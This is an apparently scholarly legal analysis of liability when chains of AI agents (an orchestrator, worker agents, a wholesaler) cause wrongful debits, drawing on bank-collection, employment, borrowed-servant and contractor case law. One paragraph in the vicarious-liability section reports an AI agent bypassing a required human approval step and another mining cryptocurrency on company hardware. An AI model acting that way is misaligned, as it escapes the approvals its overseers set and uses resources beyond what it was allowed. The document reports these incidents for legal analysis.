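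The Lumber Bridge bank stamped the cheque "Paid" and charged the account of the customer who had written it. But instead of money, it sent Richmond a draft on a bank in Greensboro, where it didn't have enough funds, and the draft bounced. Richmond sent a man to Lumber Bridge, but he got only promises. Richmond then charged the loss to Atlanta, and each bank charged the one before it until the loss reached Malloy Brothers. They could no longer claim from the person who had written the cheque, because the Lumber Bridge bank had marked it as paid and Richmond had accepted the draft.

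Malloy Brothers sued Richmond, with which they had never dealt. Under the New York rule they would have lost. But a Florida statute protected a bank that forwarded a cheque in the usual way, and the Court held that the statute made the Massachusetts rule part of their contract with the Perry bank. The Perry bank therefore had implied authority to use a sub-agent, and that sub-agent had authority to use another. This made Richmond the brothers' agent, so they could sue it directly. Justice Sutherland wrote that the banks in between had served only as instruments for passing the cheque along.

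Richmond was liable because an agent that collects a debt must normally insist on money. Richmond objected that a Federal Reserve regulation allowed it to send cheques directly to the banks they were drawn on. Sutherland replied that permission to send a cheque did not include permission to accept a draft in return. Authority to do something includes whatever is necessary to do it, but accepting a draft was not necessary, because the Lumber Bridge bank could have sent currency.

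Richmond also relied on banking custom. Its own evidence was that banks usually sent a draft but sometimes sent currency, and the evidence did not show who was entitled to choose. Malloy Brothers had not known about the practice. The Court held that such an uncertain custom could not replace a settled rule of law.

So the brothers had authorised every link in the chain, but no bank in it had authority to change the job. None of the sub-agents could waive the requirement of payment in money on the brothers' behalf. (The Reserve Banks later changed their published terms to put more of this risk on depositors.)

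### The rule that won, and whether it suits AI agents

American law eventually adopted the Massachusetts rule for cheques. Section 4-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on which every American state has based its commercial law, requires a collecting bank to use ordinary care but provides that it is not liable for another bank's insolvency, neglect, misconduct, mistake or default. According to the official comment, which names both old rules, the Code adopts the Massachusetts one. A bank must still choose the next bank carefully and give it proper instructions.

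The same rule is not necessarily right for AI agents. Banks collect huge numbers of cheques, charge very little for each, and follow much the same steps every time. Regulators supervise the banks, which are usually solvent and stamp the cheques they handle, so a customer can find the careless bank and expect it to pay. A worker agent that an orchestrator found on the web during a run may come from a small company in another country, and its work is not standard.

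The arguments for the New York rule are correspondingly stronger. O's orchestrator chose S, and the wholesaler doesn't know that S exists. O can decide which suppliers the orchestrator may consider, inspect them and require them to carry insurance. The best argument against applying the rule is that O may have no practical way to inspect thousands of suppliers, but O decided to let its product choose among that many and could have offered a shorter list.

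### Cases A and B under the two rules

Suppose O ran the orchestrator as a service with S as its sub-agent, neither contract limits liability, and the wrong debit costs the wholesaler itself $200,000 in investigators' fees and lost business.

In Case A, the orchestrator put the wrong firm on the list and S's agent followed it exactly. If the matching method was careless, O is liable to the wholesaler for the $200,000 under either rule, because the mistake was O's own. The rules differ only if S was also careless in failing to ask a question. O would answer for that failure under the New York rule, while under the Massachusetts rule the wholesaler would have to claim from S for S's part.

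The choice of rule matters much more in Case B, where the list was correct and S's agent debited an extra account. If S was careless, O owes the wholesaler $200,000 under the New York rule and can then claim the money from S. Under the Massachusetts rule, the wholesaler must claim from S. If S is bankrupt, O bears the loss under the New York rule and the wholesaler bears it under the Massachusetts rule.

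O could still be liable in Case B under the Massachusetts rule. The New York bank in *Exchange National Bank* accepted that it had to give the Newark bank proper instructions, and a permission is a kind of instruction. If O's orchestrator let S's agent debit any account when the job required only the listed ones, O may have failed even this lighter duty. O might also be liable for choosing S carelessly. O could not easily defend itself by showing that the orchestrator had read S's agent card, since S wrote the card.

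Neither rule helps the wholesaler in Case C, where nobody was careless, unless O promised a correct result.

Both bank rules govern what a bank owes its customer, and the outside firm that lost $1,000,000 is not a customer of anyone involved. It therefore cannot use the New York rule to hold O responsible for S, just as a stranger could not have sued the Perry bank for a mistake in Richmond. A separate doctrine makes employers liable to outsiders for their employees' wrongs, but S is not an employee of O or the wholesaler in any ordinary sense.

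The firm can sue each company for its own carelessness. Agency law doesn't give S a defence, because an agent is liable for its own torts even if it was following its principal's instructions. This is a little stricter than how towage courts describe the liability of helper tugs, but the result in Case A may be the same, since the firm must still show that S was careless in carrying out the list.

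The bank rules may still affect the firm indirectly. Suppose a court orders the wholesaler to pay the firm $1,000,000 for Case B, perhaps because the wholesaler carelessly allowed large debits without approval. Under the New York rule, the wholesaler can try to recover some or all of that from O. Under the Massachusetts rule, it must usually try to recover it from S. If the wholesaler is bankrupt, the firm would normally have to share the proceeds of the wholesaler's claim against O with the other creditors. If the wholesaler owed $10,000,000 in total, the firm would receive about a tenth of whatever that claim brought in.

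### Whether permission covers every later link

All of this assumes that the wholesaler authorised O to use S. Under the Restatement, authority to appoint a sub-agent can be actual or apparent. O would have apparent authority only if S reasonably believed, because of something traceable to the wholesaler, that O was entitled to appoint it. S had seen nothing from the wholesaler, so O needs actual authority.

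Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. The wholesaler communicated mostly through settings. In a blog post on AI agents, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to treat settings and permission toggles as evidence of express authority. It adds that a user who repeatedly lets an AI agent do a kind of task without intervening may give it implied authority. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, by the law firm Venable, also treats a system's design and access controls as evidence of authority, but warns that courts have not settled the limits of a company's exposure.

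The case is simplest if the wholesaler gave its orchestrator an allowlist of worker agents. If S was on the list, the wholesaler authorised S. If not, O exceeded its authority by letting the orchestrator engage S. If the wholesaler instead switched on an option to "use external agents as needed", it probably authorised S too, provided S's work was part of the job.

An option that was on by default is more doubtful evidence of the wholesaler's wishes, because the wholesaler may never have seen it and O itself chose the default. O's case would be stronger if the wholesaler had received reports naming outside agents after earlier runs and had not objected.

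Suppose S's agent engages a third company's agent to match account names, and that agent engages a fourth company's. O might cite *Malloy* to argue that permission to use one sub-agent covers the next, but the depositors in *Malloy* had dealt with the Perry bank under a statute that expressly contemplated forwarding. Forwarding was also the normal way to collect a distant cheque, and everybody knew where the cheque had to end up. No comparable practice exists for AI agents. If anything, *Malloy* helps the wholesaler, because the Court refused to bind depositors to a custom that was uncertain and unknown to them. A practice under which AI agents only sometimes delegate further is at least as uncertain.

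Sutherland's test of necessity is a better guide. If S needed a Brazilian payment company to debit an account in Brazil, permission to make the debit probably included permission to use one. If S's agent passed the work to a cheaper agent simply because it could, the wholesaler's general permission to use outside agents is weaker evidence that the wholesaler agreed to that transfer.

The same test limits what the later agents may do. If the wholesaler authorised debits only from customers with unpaid invoices, a fourth company's agent has no authority to debit anyone else, even if every appointment in the chain was valid. Unlike a bank forwarding a cheque, each agent can also restate the job in slightly different words, so a worker agent five steps down may follow its instructions exactly and still do something the wholesaler never allowed.

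A supplier also can't safely rely on its software to judge when delegation is allowed. Gabison and Xian note that many tasks are unsuitable for delegation because they involve sensitive information, and that a human agent may recognise this while an AI agent would need clear instructions. A human accountant, for example, would probably hesitate to send a client's bank details to a stranger. O should therefore design the orchestrator to stop when the settings don't clearly allow a new supplier.

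If a link is unauthorised, the company that made the appointment has broken its duty to stay within its authority and will normally have to compensate its principal for the harm. This is a sensible result between the wholesaler and O, but it could be unfortunate for the outside firm. The wholesaler would argue that it never authorised S and shouldn't have to answer for it, and the firm would have one fewer company to sue on that ground. The firm could reply that the wholesaler was careless to run software that could exceed its authority.

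The wholesaler may also approve an unauthorised appointment afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. This generally requires knowledge of the important facts. A wholesaler that learned about the wrong debit and deliberately kept the $1,000,000 would risk ratifying the debit. In the three accidents, the money was gone before anybody noticed, so ratification is unlikely.

### Workday's software and the employers who used it

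American courts have not yet decided who answers for a chain of AI agents under these rules, but one has considered whether a supplier of AI software can be its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

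Workday argued that it was a software vendor and not covered by the employment statutes. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the main claims. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a company can be such an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, and that rejecting job applicants is one of those functions.

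Lin thought it irrelevant that software screened the applications. If employers had hired a firm whose staff read them, the firm would have had to obey the discrimination laws. She saw no reason why a firm should escape those laws by selling a program that made the same decisions.

She did not mean that every software vendor is an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has not taken part in the decision, and neither has an email provider that delivers a rejection. Workday's tools were different because, according to Mobley, they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

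Lin also tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical. In it, a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would fail unless they knew what was happening. So if the vendor was not the employers' agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

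Lin's distinction helps classify worker agents. In Case A, S's agent did little more than an email program does, since it carried out decisions the orchestrator had already made. In Case B, it decided for itself that the outside firm's account belonged to a debtor, which is closer to screening applicants.

But *Mobley* would not by itself make S liable to the firm. Mobley could sue Workday because Congress had forbidden "any agent" of an employer to discriminate. No similar statute covers careless debits in general. Lin's idea of an agent also differs from the Restatement's, which requires that the principal control the agent. Workday's customers apparently did not control it tightly, and Lin treated that as a reason to hold Workday liable separately. A court deciding an ordinary agency case might treat it as evidence that Workday was not an agent.

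The ruling was also preliminary. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Mobley still had to prove the claims that survived. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. She also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided discrimination by employers in breach of California law, though she let Mobley amend that claim.

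In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this a low bar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that this was the first of two steps, and that employers typically ask the court to undo the certification after the parties exchange evidence. In June 2026, the judge also let claims under California law continue because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

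Workday tried to break up the group claims on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by then, and the plaintiffs also wanted nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI features had scored, sorted or screened most of those who had joined. Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them. Workday also said that applicants in the plaintiffs' declarations reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

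Workday also argued that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday was an agent. The argument has some merit, because an employer that lets software reject people automatically has delegated more than an employer whose recruiters read every application and glance at a score. If agency depends on such details, a supplier could be an agent for one customer and only a vendor for another, with the same product. That would be manageable in a dispute over one $1,000,000 debit, but it could make it very difficult for thousands of people to bring a claim together.

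Nobody has yet proved that Workday was any employer's agent. Lin is due to hear both of its requests on 9 March 2027.

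## Vicarious liability: whose worker was it?

The bank rules settle what a company owes its own customer, so they give little help to the outside firm that lost $1,000,000. Vicarious liability lets a stranger collect from an employer for harm its worker wrongly caused. For example, if a delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can collect from the driver's employer, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the driver well.

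If courts treated AI agents the same way, the firm would not have to find a careless engineer or manager. It would only have to show that an AI agent did its job badly and which company the agent was working for. Judges have a lot of experience deciding which company a worker was working for, because employers have long lent workers to one another, but they have no experience with workers that aren't people.

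### The two questions a court asks

The UK Supreme Court restated the English rules in 2023 in *BXB*, in which a woman sued the Jehovah's Witnesses because an elder had raped her. A court must ask whether the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee or in a position "akin to employment", which excludes someone who runs an independent business. It looks at who controls the work and who benefits, how far the work is part of the organisation's own activity, who can appoint and remove the worker, and whether there is a hierarchy. The elder was unpaid, but he met this test because the organisation gave him his duties and could take them away.

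The court must also ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with the authorised work that it can fairly treat the worker as acting in the course of that work. The judges decided that the rape was not closely enough connected, so the organisation did not have to pay. American courts similarly ask whether the worker acted within the "scope of employment".

Another example in the *BXB* judgment involves an internal auditor at the supermarket company Morrisons, who had the job of passing payroll data to the outside auditors. He did, but he also put a copy on the internet because he held a grudge over a disciplinary matter. Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta against the company rather than doing its business.

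An AI agent's departures from its instructions usually look more like excessive zeal. IMDA's group heard about an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step. An employee who did that would have broken a rule, but would probably still have been acting in the course of employment. IMDA also mentions an agent that began using a company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which is much harder to fit within the course of employment. The payments agent in Case B resembles the agent that fixed the bug, because S offered it to debit accounts and it debited the wrong one.

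### Why employers pay, and whether the reasons hold for software

In 2012 the UK Supreme Court decided who should answer for sexual abuse by members of a Catholic teaching order, in a case usually called *Christian Brothers*. Lord Phillips gave five reasons for making an employer pay:

- The employer is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance.
- The employee was acting on the employer's behalf.
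- The activity was probably part of the employer's business.
- The employer created the risk by giving the employee that work.
- The employee was to some degree under the employer's control.

Later judges have not given these equal weight. In *BXB*, the court said that a couple of them have little force, and that the core idea is simpler: an organisation that takes the benefit of people's work should bear the cost of the wrongs they commit while doing it. Benedict made a similar argument for the owners of the lighter *Republic*, that whoever profits from an operation should bear its risk to strangers. He lost because the tug's crew were not the ship's employees, and vicarious liability still has that limit.

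The argument from benefit applies equally to software. S earns its fee whether a clerk or a program makes the debit, and either way S created the risk by offering the service. The argument from money is stronger for software, because an injured person cannot sue a program but can at least sue a careless employee, although few employees could pay $1,000,000.

Lord Phillips observed that many employees have skills that nobody else in the company could direct, so control now means that an employer can say what an employee does, not how. The same is roughly true of a company using an AI agent built on a language model. In some respects the company has more control over the agent than an employer has over an employee, because it can test the same agent on ten thousand invented invoices and correct every copy overnight. But it has less control during a run if nobody is watching.

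Vicarious liability also creates incentives. In the *Viasystems* case, Lord Justice Rix said that liability encourages employers to control a risk, and that they can spread its cost through their prices and insurance. Human workers have other reasons to be careful, such as keeping a job and a reputation, but an AI agent has no salary to lose, so legal incentives can only act on the companies behind it.

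The reasons for the rule therefore still apply fairly well, but they don't show which company should be liable, because the wholesaler, O and S all expected to benefit from the run, all helped to create the risk, and each controlled part of it.

### Workers on loan

A worker agent that takes instructions from another company's orchestrator has its closest human parallel in the borrowed servant, an employee whom one employer has lent to another. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *The Standard Oil Company v. Anderson* (1909).

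Anderson worked in the hold of the *Susquehanna* for Torrence, a stevedore who was loading the ship with cases of Standard Oil's oil. A steam winch on the dock lifted the cases and lowered them through the hatch. Standard Oil owned the winch and employed the winchman, and Torrence paid the company $1.50 a thousand for the hoisting. The winchman could not tell from his position when to hoist or lower, so one of Torrence's men signaled him from the deck with a whistle. The winchman lowered a load before the signal, and it struck Anderson.

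Standard Oil argued that the winchman had become Torrence's servant for that job because he followed whistle signals from Torrence's man. Justice Moody answered by asking whose work the winchman was doing. He wrote that a court can usually tell from who had the power to control and direct the worker, but that it must not confuse that power with "mere suggestion as to details or the necessary cooperation" between people doing different parts of a larger job. The whistle gave the winchman information about the hatch without putting him under Torrence's command. Standard Oil had to pay because it had chosen to do the hoisting itself, for a price and with its own man.

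In support, Moody cited a Massachusetts case about a driver whose employer sent him, with a horse and wagon, to work for an electric light company. The light company told him each day what to do and where to go. The court held that a jury could still find that the driver was his regular employer's servant, because the light company was only pointing out the work that his employer had agreed to do.

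Moody contrasted this with an English case in which a shipowner had supplied sailors to a stevedore, who chose their tasks and supervised them. In that case, the stevedore was the master. Moody also noted that a passenger in a hired carriage is not normally responsible for the driver's carelessness, but may be if the passenger specifically directs the careless act.

The captain and crew of the helper tug *Winnie* also worked to whistle signals, but a Louisiana court treated those signals as orders. The cases differ because the two tug captains had agreed that the *Canulette*'s captain was in charge, whereas Torrence controlled only the timing of the winchman's loads.

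The English equivalent is *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1946. The harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver injured a man by driving the crane carelessly. The hire contract stated that the driver was the stevedores' employee.

The Lords still held the board liable. The board had to prove that responsibility had passed to the stevedores, which Viscount Simon called a heavy burden. To do so, it had to show that the stevedores had the right to control how the driver did the careless act, whether or not they had actually given him any orders. The stevedores could tell him what to lift but not how to drive the crane, and bad driving had caused the injury. The clause in the contract could not change the board's liability to the injured man.

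In *Donovan v Laing, Wharton and Down Construction Syndicate Ltd* (1893), the lender had also supplied a crane and driver to a firm that was loading a ship, but it escaped liability. The Court of Appeal found that the driver had to work the crane under the firm's "entire and absolute control", so the lender was not liable for how he worked it. Lord Esher thought that the lender might still have been liable if the driver had neglected the crane and let it get out of order. It is not obvious that the firm in *Mersey Docks*, half a century later, ran its crane differently enough to explain the different outcome. Lord Phillips said in 2012 that the *Mersey Docks* test made a transfer of liability almost impossible in practice, and that this may have been the intention.

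### When both employers pay

For about 180 years, English courts assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a worker's wrong. The Court of Appeal dropped that assumption in 2005 in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*.

Viasystems hired a company to install air conditioning in its factory. That company subcontracted the ducting work to Darwell, which got fitters and fitters' mates from CAT, a company that supplied only labour. A self-employed fitter working for Darwell supervised them. One of the mates foolishly crawled through a section of ducting and broke part of the fire protection system, flooding the factory.

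The trial judge held CAT liable and cleared Darwell. The appeal judges held both companies liable, but for different reasons. Lord Justice May kept to the control test from *Mersey Docks* and asked who was entitled, and in theory obliged, to stop the mate doing what he did. He thought the sensible answer was both companies. Lord Justice Rix doubted that everything should depend on control. He asked whether the worker was so much a part of the work, business or organisation of both employers that both should be responsible for him.

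Lord Justice May expected companies that jointly controlled a worker to have equal control, and so to share the loss equally. Mondaq's *Vicarious liability* reports that Darwell and CAT each had to contribute 50 per cent. *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer*, a note by the law firm Pinsent Masons, identifies possible consequences for outsourcing contracts, and engaging a stranger's AI agent for part of a job is a kind of outsourcing.

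The Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach in *Christian Brothers*. The bodies that ran the school employed the brothers who taught there under contracts, while the religious order had sent them there and governed their lives. The court held both the order and the bodies that ran the school vicariously liable. Under May's test the order might well have escaped liability, because it did not direct the teaching.

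### Case B with a clerk

Suppose S had sent a human clerk to handle the payments in Case B, and O's manager had given the clerk a correct list. While looking up the accounts, the clerk carelessly decides that the outside firm's account belongs to a customer on the list, and debits it.

S would be liable under *Standard Oil* because it had agreed to make the debits for a fee, with its own clerk and by its own methods. The list told the clerk which debts to collect, much as the light company told the driver where to go. O's manager would have to do much more than hand over a list to become the clerk's master.

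*Mersey Docks* gives the same result more directly. The clerk was careless in deciding whose account it was, so S is liable if it alone could tell the clerk how to make that decision. S might try to protect itself with a clause in its standard terms making its workers the customer's employees while on a job. The harbour board's contract had such a clause, and it did not work against the injured man, although such a clause may still help a lender recover the money from the borrower afterwards.

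The outcome under *Viasystems* depends on facts not given here. If O's manager could inspect each debit before it went out, O and S could both have stopped this one, and by May's reasoning both should pay. Rix would look at how the clerk fitted into each business. A clerk who came for one afternoon would not be part of O's organisation, but one who worked in O's office every day and dealt with its customers in its name might be. If both companies are liable, the firm can collect the $1,000,000 from either, and each would probably bear $500,000 in the end.

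May added that a court is very unlikely to hold two employers vicariously liable if one of them was also personally at fault. For example, if O carelessly gave the clerk access to every account, the firm can sue O for that carelessness.

O looks even less like a master when the worker is the payments agent rather than the clerk, because under A2A the orchestrator cannot see the worker agent's tools or plan, let alone dictate them. S's agent may also serve thousands of other customers on the same day, so it is hardly part of O's organisation. By analogy with borrowed workers, S alone should normally be liable in Case B.

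O would be more likely to be held vicariously liable if its orchestrator sent a detailed procedure for matching accounts that S's agent had to follow, or if the orchestrator had to confirm each debit before it went out. If the wholesaler had bought a copy of S's software and run it on its own machines, S would be more like a company that sells cranes than one that lends a crane with a driver.

### No person, no wrong

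The analysis so far treats the payments agent as if it were the clerk, which English law almost certainly does not allow. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong that someone else committed. The winchman in *Standard Oil* was himself liable to Anderson, as Moody pointed out. An AI agent owes nobody a duty and cannot commit a tort, so its supposed employer has no wrong to answer for.

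The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, adopted this view in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for it. The taskforce published the final version in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version kept the earlier draft's conclusion that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable too. The statement doesn't bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

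Employers remain vicariously liable for employees who misuse AI. Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group that the drafters consulted, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that the analysis is the same as for any other careless employee. The firm must therefore find a careless person at S. If an engineer there released the payments agent without testing how it matches names to accounts, the firm can hold S liable for the engineer's carelessness.

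The lack of vicarious liability for an agent's mistakes matters when the company using the agent was not itself at fault. Imagine that clerks at a company, S, used to debit the wrong account once in every 10,000 transactions, usually through carelessness. S replaces them with a payments agent that makes the same mistake once in 50,000. S tested the agent thoroughly and monitors the results, and no reasonable company would have done more. Over a million debits, the number of wrong ones falls from 100 to 20. But to make S pay, the agent's 20 victims would have to show that S itself had done something wrong, which most of the clerks' 100 victims would not have had to do.

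Outsiders as a group are better off, since there are fewer accidents. The 20 are worse off than if a clerk had made the same mistake. S saves the clerks' wages and also sheds its liability for their mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever takes the benefit should bear the cost.

The taskforce would probably reply that negligence can deal with most of this. It thinks a careless user of AI and a developer of a narrowly targeted application are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A court could decide, for instance, that a reasonable supplier would never let an AI agent debit $1,000,000 from an account that was not on the list, and the 20 victims would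 then have a claim. If judges raise the standard of care far enough, suppliers will pay for nearly every mistake their agents make, though a supplier that can afford good expert witnesses will still sometimes win.

IMDA's group of lawyers in Singapore found the same weakness through a different argument. The group thought that a court can "look through" an AI agent to the company behind it when the agent follows its instructions, because the agent is then carrying out that company's intention. This works for Case A, in which the payments agent did as the orchestrator asked, but it works badly for Case B, because nobody intended the extra debit. Vicarious liability deals with that situation when the worker is a human clerk.

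### Three ways around the objection

Anat Lior proposed the most direct reply in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She compares AI systems to agents and the people or companies behind them to principals, and would apply *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. The company would be strictly liable for harm its AI does in the course of its work. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she calls it a fallacy to treat AI as an independent agent without a principal, and argues that tort rules are flexible enough to handle AI systems.

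Lior's analogy keeps the result of the old rule without requiring that software be able to agree to an appointment or be sued. Courts have extended vicarious liability before, to unpaid elders and to teaching brothers who had taken vows of poverty. But each of those cases involved a human wrongdoer, so the judges relaxed the requirement of employment, not the requirement of a wrong. DeMott views agentic AI as a tool that one party makes and another uses, and on that view there would be no agent on which to base the analogy.

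Gabison and Xian offer Lior some support. Software has features of both a product and a service, and they suggest that AI agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. Negligence with possible vicarious liability is the usual rule for services, so it may suit such agents better than the rules for defective goods. They acknowledge that many scholars draw the opposite conclusion, because an AI agent cannot consent to an agency relationship and its users cannot easily find its defects.

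In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that a court can judge whether an AI agent's conduct was wrongful even though present agents have no intentions. Negligence law already holds people to an objective standard. A driver who did his best is still liable if a reasonable driver would have braked. A court can apply a similar standard to an AI agent's conduct and hold the people and companies that use the agent liable if it falls short. They also argue that a company should not owe a lighter duty of care because it replaced a human agent with a program.

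This would close the gap in the example of the 50,000 transactions. If a reasonable clerk would not have debited the account, S pays, however well it tested its agent. But the standard is hard to choose. An AI agent may avoid nearly all the mistakes that clerks make and then make one that no clerk would. If courts compare it with a reasonable human, S pays for that mistake even though its agent is much safer overall. If they compare it with a reasonable AI agent, S may escape liability because every agent on the market sometimes makes the same mistake. The AI standard would also have to rise as the technology improves, so a court would need evidence of what other agents could do at the time.

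The most elaborate scheme is in Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner's *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which argues that AI creates several kinds of risk and that no one rule suits them all. When an identifiable algorithm makes a wrong decision of its own, Beckers and Teubner would hold the company that uses it vicariously liable. The software would need a limited legal status for this purpose, enough to count as the company's assistant but not to own property. When people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, they would treat them as a single enterprise and make the businesses behind it pay. When harm comes from many interconnected systems and nobody can attribute it to any one of them, a collective fund would compensate the victim.

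None of these scholars discusses the three accidents, so the results in this table are inferences from their general positions:

| Proposal | Case A: wrong firm on the list | Case B: extra debit | Case C: mismatched numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lior | The company behind the orchestrator pays | S pays | Somebody pays only if the court doesn't require a mistake by any AI agent |
| Ayres and Balkin | The company behind the orchestrator pays, because a reasonable clerk would have checked more than the name | S pays, because a reasonable clerk would have kept to the list | Probably nobody pays |
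| Beckers and Teubner | The company using the orchestrator pays, or the whole enterprise if staff and software drew up the list together | The company using the payments agent pays | The fund probably pays |

Lior's analogy and Ayres and Balkin's standard give similar results in the first two cases, but neither settles whether "the company behind the orchestrator" is O or the wholesaler. In the borrowed servant cases, a court can start with the worker's contract of employment. The harbour board had hired the crane driver, paid him and could dismiss him, so it had to prove that somebody else was responsible. An orchestrator that O wrote, the wholesaler configured and a third company hosts has no such general employer. A legislature could create one by declaring that the company running an AI agent counts as its employer unless it proves otherwise. This rule would work much like the dominant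 mind presumption, but it wouldn't require proof that a human being was careless.

In Case A, S may also have to pay under Ayres and Balkin's approach. An employee who follows a manager's instructions can still be careless, and so can a payments agent by an objective standard. S's liability would depend on whether its agent had received enough information to notice the mismatch, as with a helper tug's duty to warn.

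The proposals differ most in Case C. The three components did what their suppliers had promised, so a clerk with the same manuals would probably have debited the same account. Vicarious liability has never covered harm that a worker causes without doing wrong. If a delivery driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian, the employer normally owes nothing. The employment analogy therefore gives no good reason to compensate the firm in Case C, although Lior's preference for strict liability might.

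Beckers and Teubner's fund could compensate the firm, but Case C fits it poorly. The fund is meant for harm that nobody can trace through a mass of interacting systems, and an investigator could easily trace this harm to two companies using "customer number" for different things. The case resembles the ones they describe only in that no single agent went wrong, and the firm would have to persuade whoever ran the fund that this was enough.

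A fund also weakens the incentive to prevent such accidents. O would have some reason to compare its manual with T's if it had to pay $1,000,000 for a mismatch, but very little if the money came from a levy on the whole industry. The boundaries between the three regimes would also cause disputes. In Case B, S would argue that the error emerged from the interaction of several systems and the fund should pay, while the fund would blame S's agent. Judges already face this kind of argument, as in Vancouver, where the result depended on whether a tug master had left too early or steered too close. With a fund, accepting S's description would free every company in the pipeline from liability.

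Courts could adopt an objective standard gradually, but the fund and the limited legal status would need legislation. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems in a 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, but did not propose it (the paper is mentioned in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI*). Mirshekari and Zargari (2026) compare several models of civil liability for AI and look favourably on both a flexible form of personality and vicarious liability for the companies involved.

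Legal personality would remove the taskforce's objection. If S's payments agent were a legal person, it could commit a tort, and S could be vicariously liable for that tort. But S might then argue that the agent was an independent business, not its employee. If a court agreed, the firm could claim only against the agent, and would recover only as much as the agent's assets or insurance could pay.

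## Contractors, careless selection and duties that cannot be handed on

S itself is almost certainly an independent contractor, however courts classify its software. A company that hires a contractor is usually not liable for harm caused by the contractor's carelessness.

Under section 409 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who hires an independent contractor is not liable for physical harm that the contractor or its workers cause, unless one of the exceptions in the next twenty sections applies. In the Indiana Supreme Court case *PSI Energy, Inc. v. Roberts*, William Roberts had developed cancer after working with asbestos insulation for a contractor. The court held that PSI was not vicariously liable for the contractor's negligence, even though Roberts had spent much of his 39-year career at PSI's power stations.

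Whether a hired party is an independent contractor depends mainly on who controls the method of work. In *Kleeman v. Rheingold*, a law firm hired a process server to deliver court papers to someone being sued. The trial judge classed the server as an independent contractor because the server chose the "exact time, place and manner" of delivery. S similarly decides how its agent finds and debits accounts, and O's orchestrator sends it little more than a list. If O runs the orchestrator as a service, O is probably the wholesaler's contractor in turn.

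### What outsourcing does to the victim

Suppose the wholesaler's own clerk carelessly debits the outside firm. The wholesaler is vicariously liable, and the firm collects its $1,000,000. If the wholesaler instead pays O to correct its bills, O engages S, and somebody at S is careless, the firm may have a claim only against S. In that case, if S has $50,000 and no insurance, the firm loses $950,000 that the wholesaler would have had to pay if its clerk had made the mistake.

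Until 1956, American trucking companies commonly used contractor arrangements to avoid liability, according to the Atlanta Injury Law Blog's *16 ways to overcome the independent contractor defense*. In 1953 the US Supreme Court described such practices as "evils that had grown up" in the industry.

The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued in 1956 that only the person at fault should pay. He thought contractors were often far richer than the people who hired them, and that the occasional insolvent one did not justify complicated exceptions. Lady Hale answered him in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), pointing out that large organisations may now outsource their responsibilities to "much poorer and un- or under-insured contractors". S could be either sort of contractor, because an orchestrator that picks from agent cards might engage a big payments company or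 two programmers with a rented server.

Still, the general rule is often fair. Gabison and Xian imagine a customer who pays a company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. The company's AI system hires one carrier for the flight and a drone company for the last stretch, and the drone drops the cake on a passer-by. The customer could not have inspected the drone or told anybody how to fly it, so making him pay for the passer-by's injuries would be odd.

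### A careless choice

A hirer remains liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising a contractor. The closest recent analogy to an orchestrator picking a worker agent is probably the US Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), which concerned freight brokers. Brokers connect sellers of goods with trucking companies, or carriers, and keep the difference between what the seller pays and the carrier charges. About 28,000 brokers arrange a third of American freight, choosing among more than 780,000 carriers.

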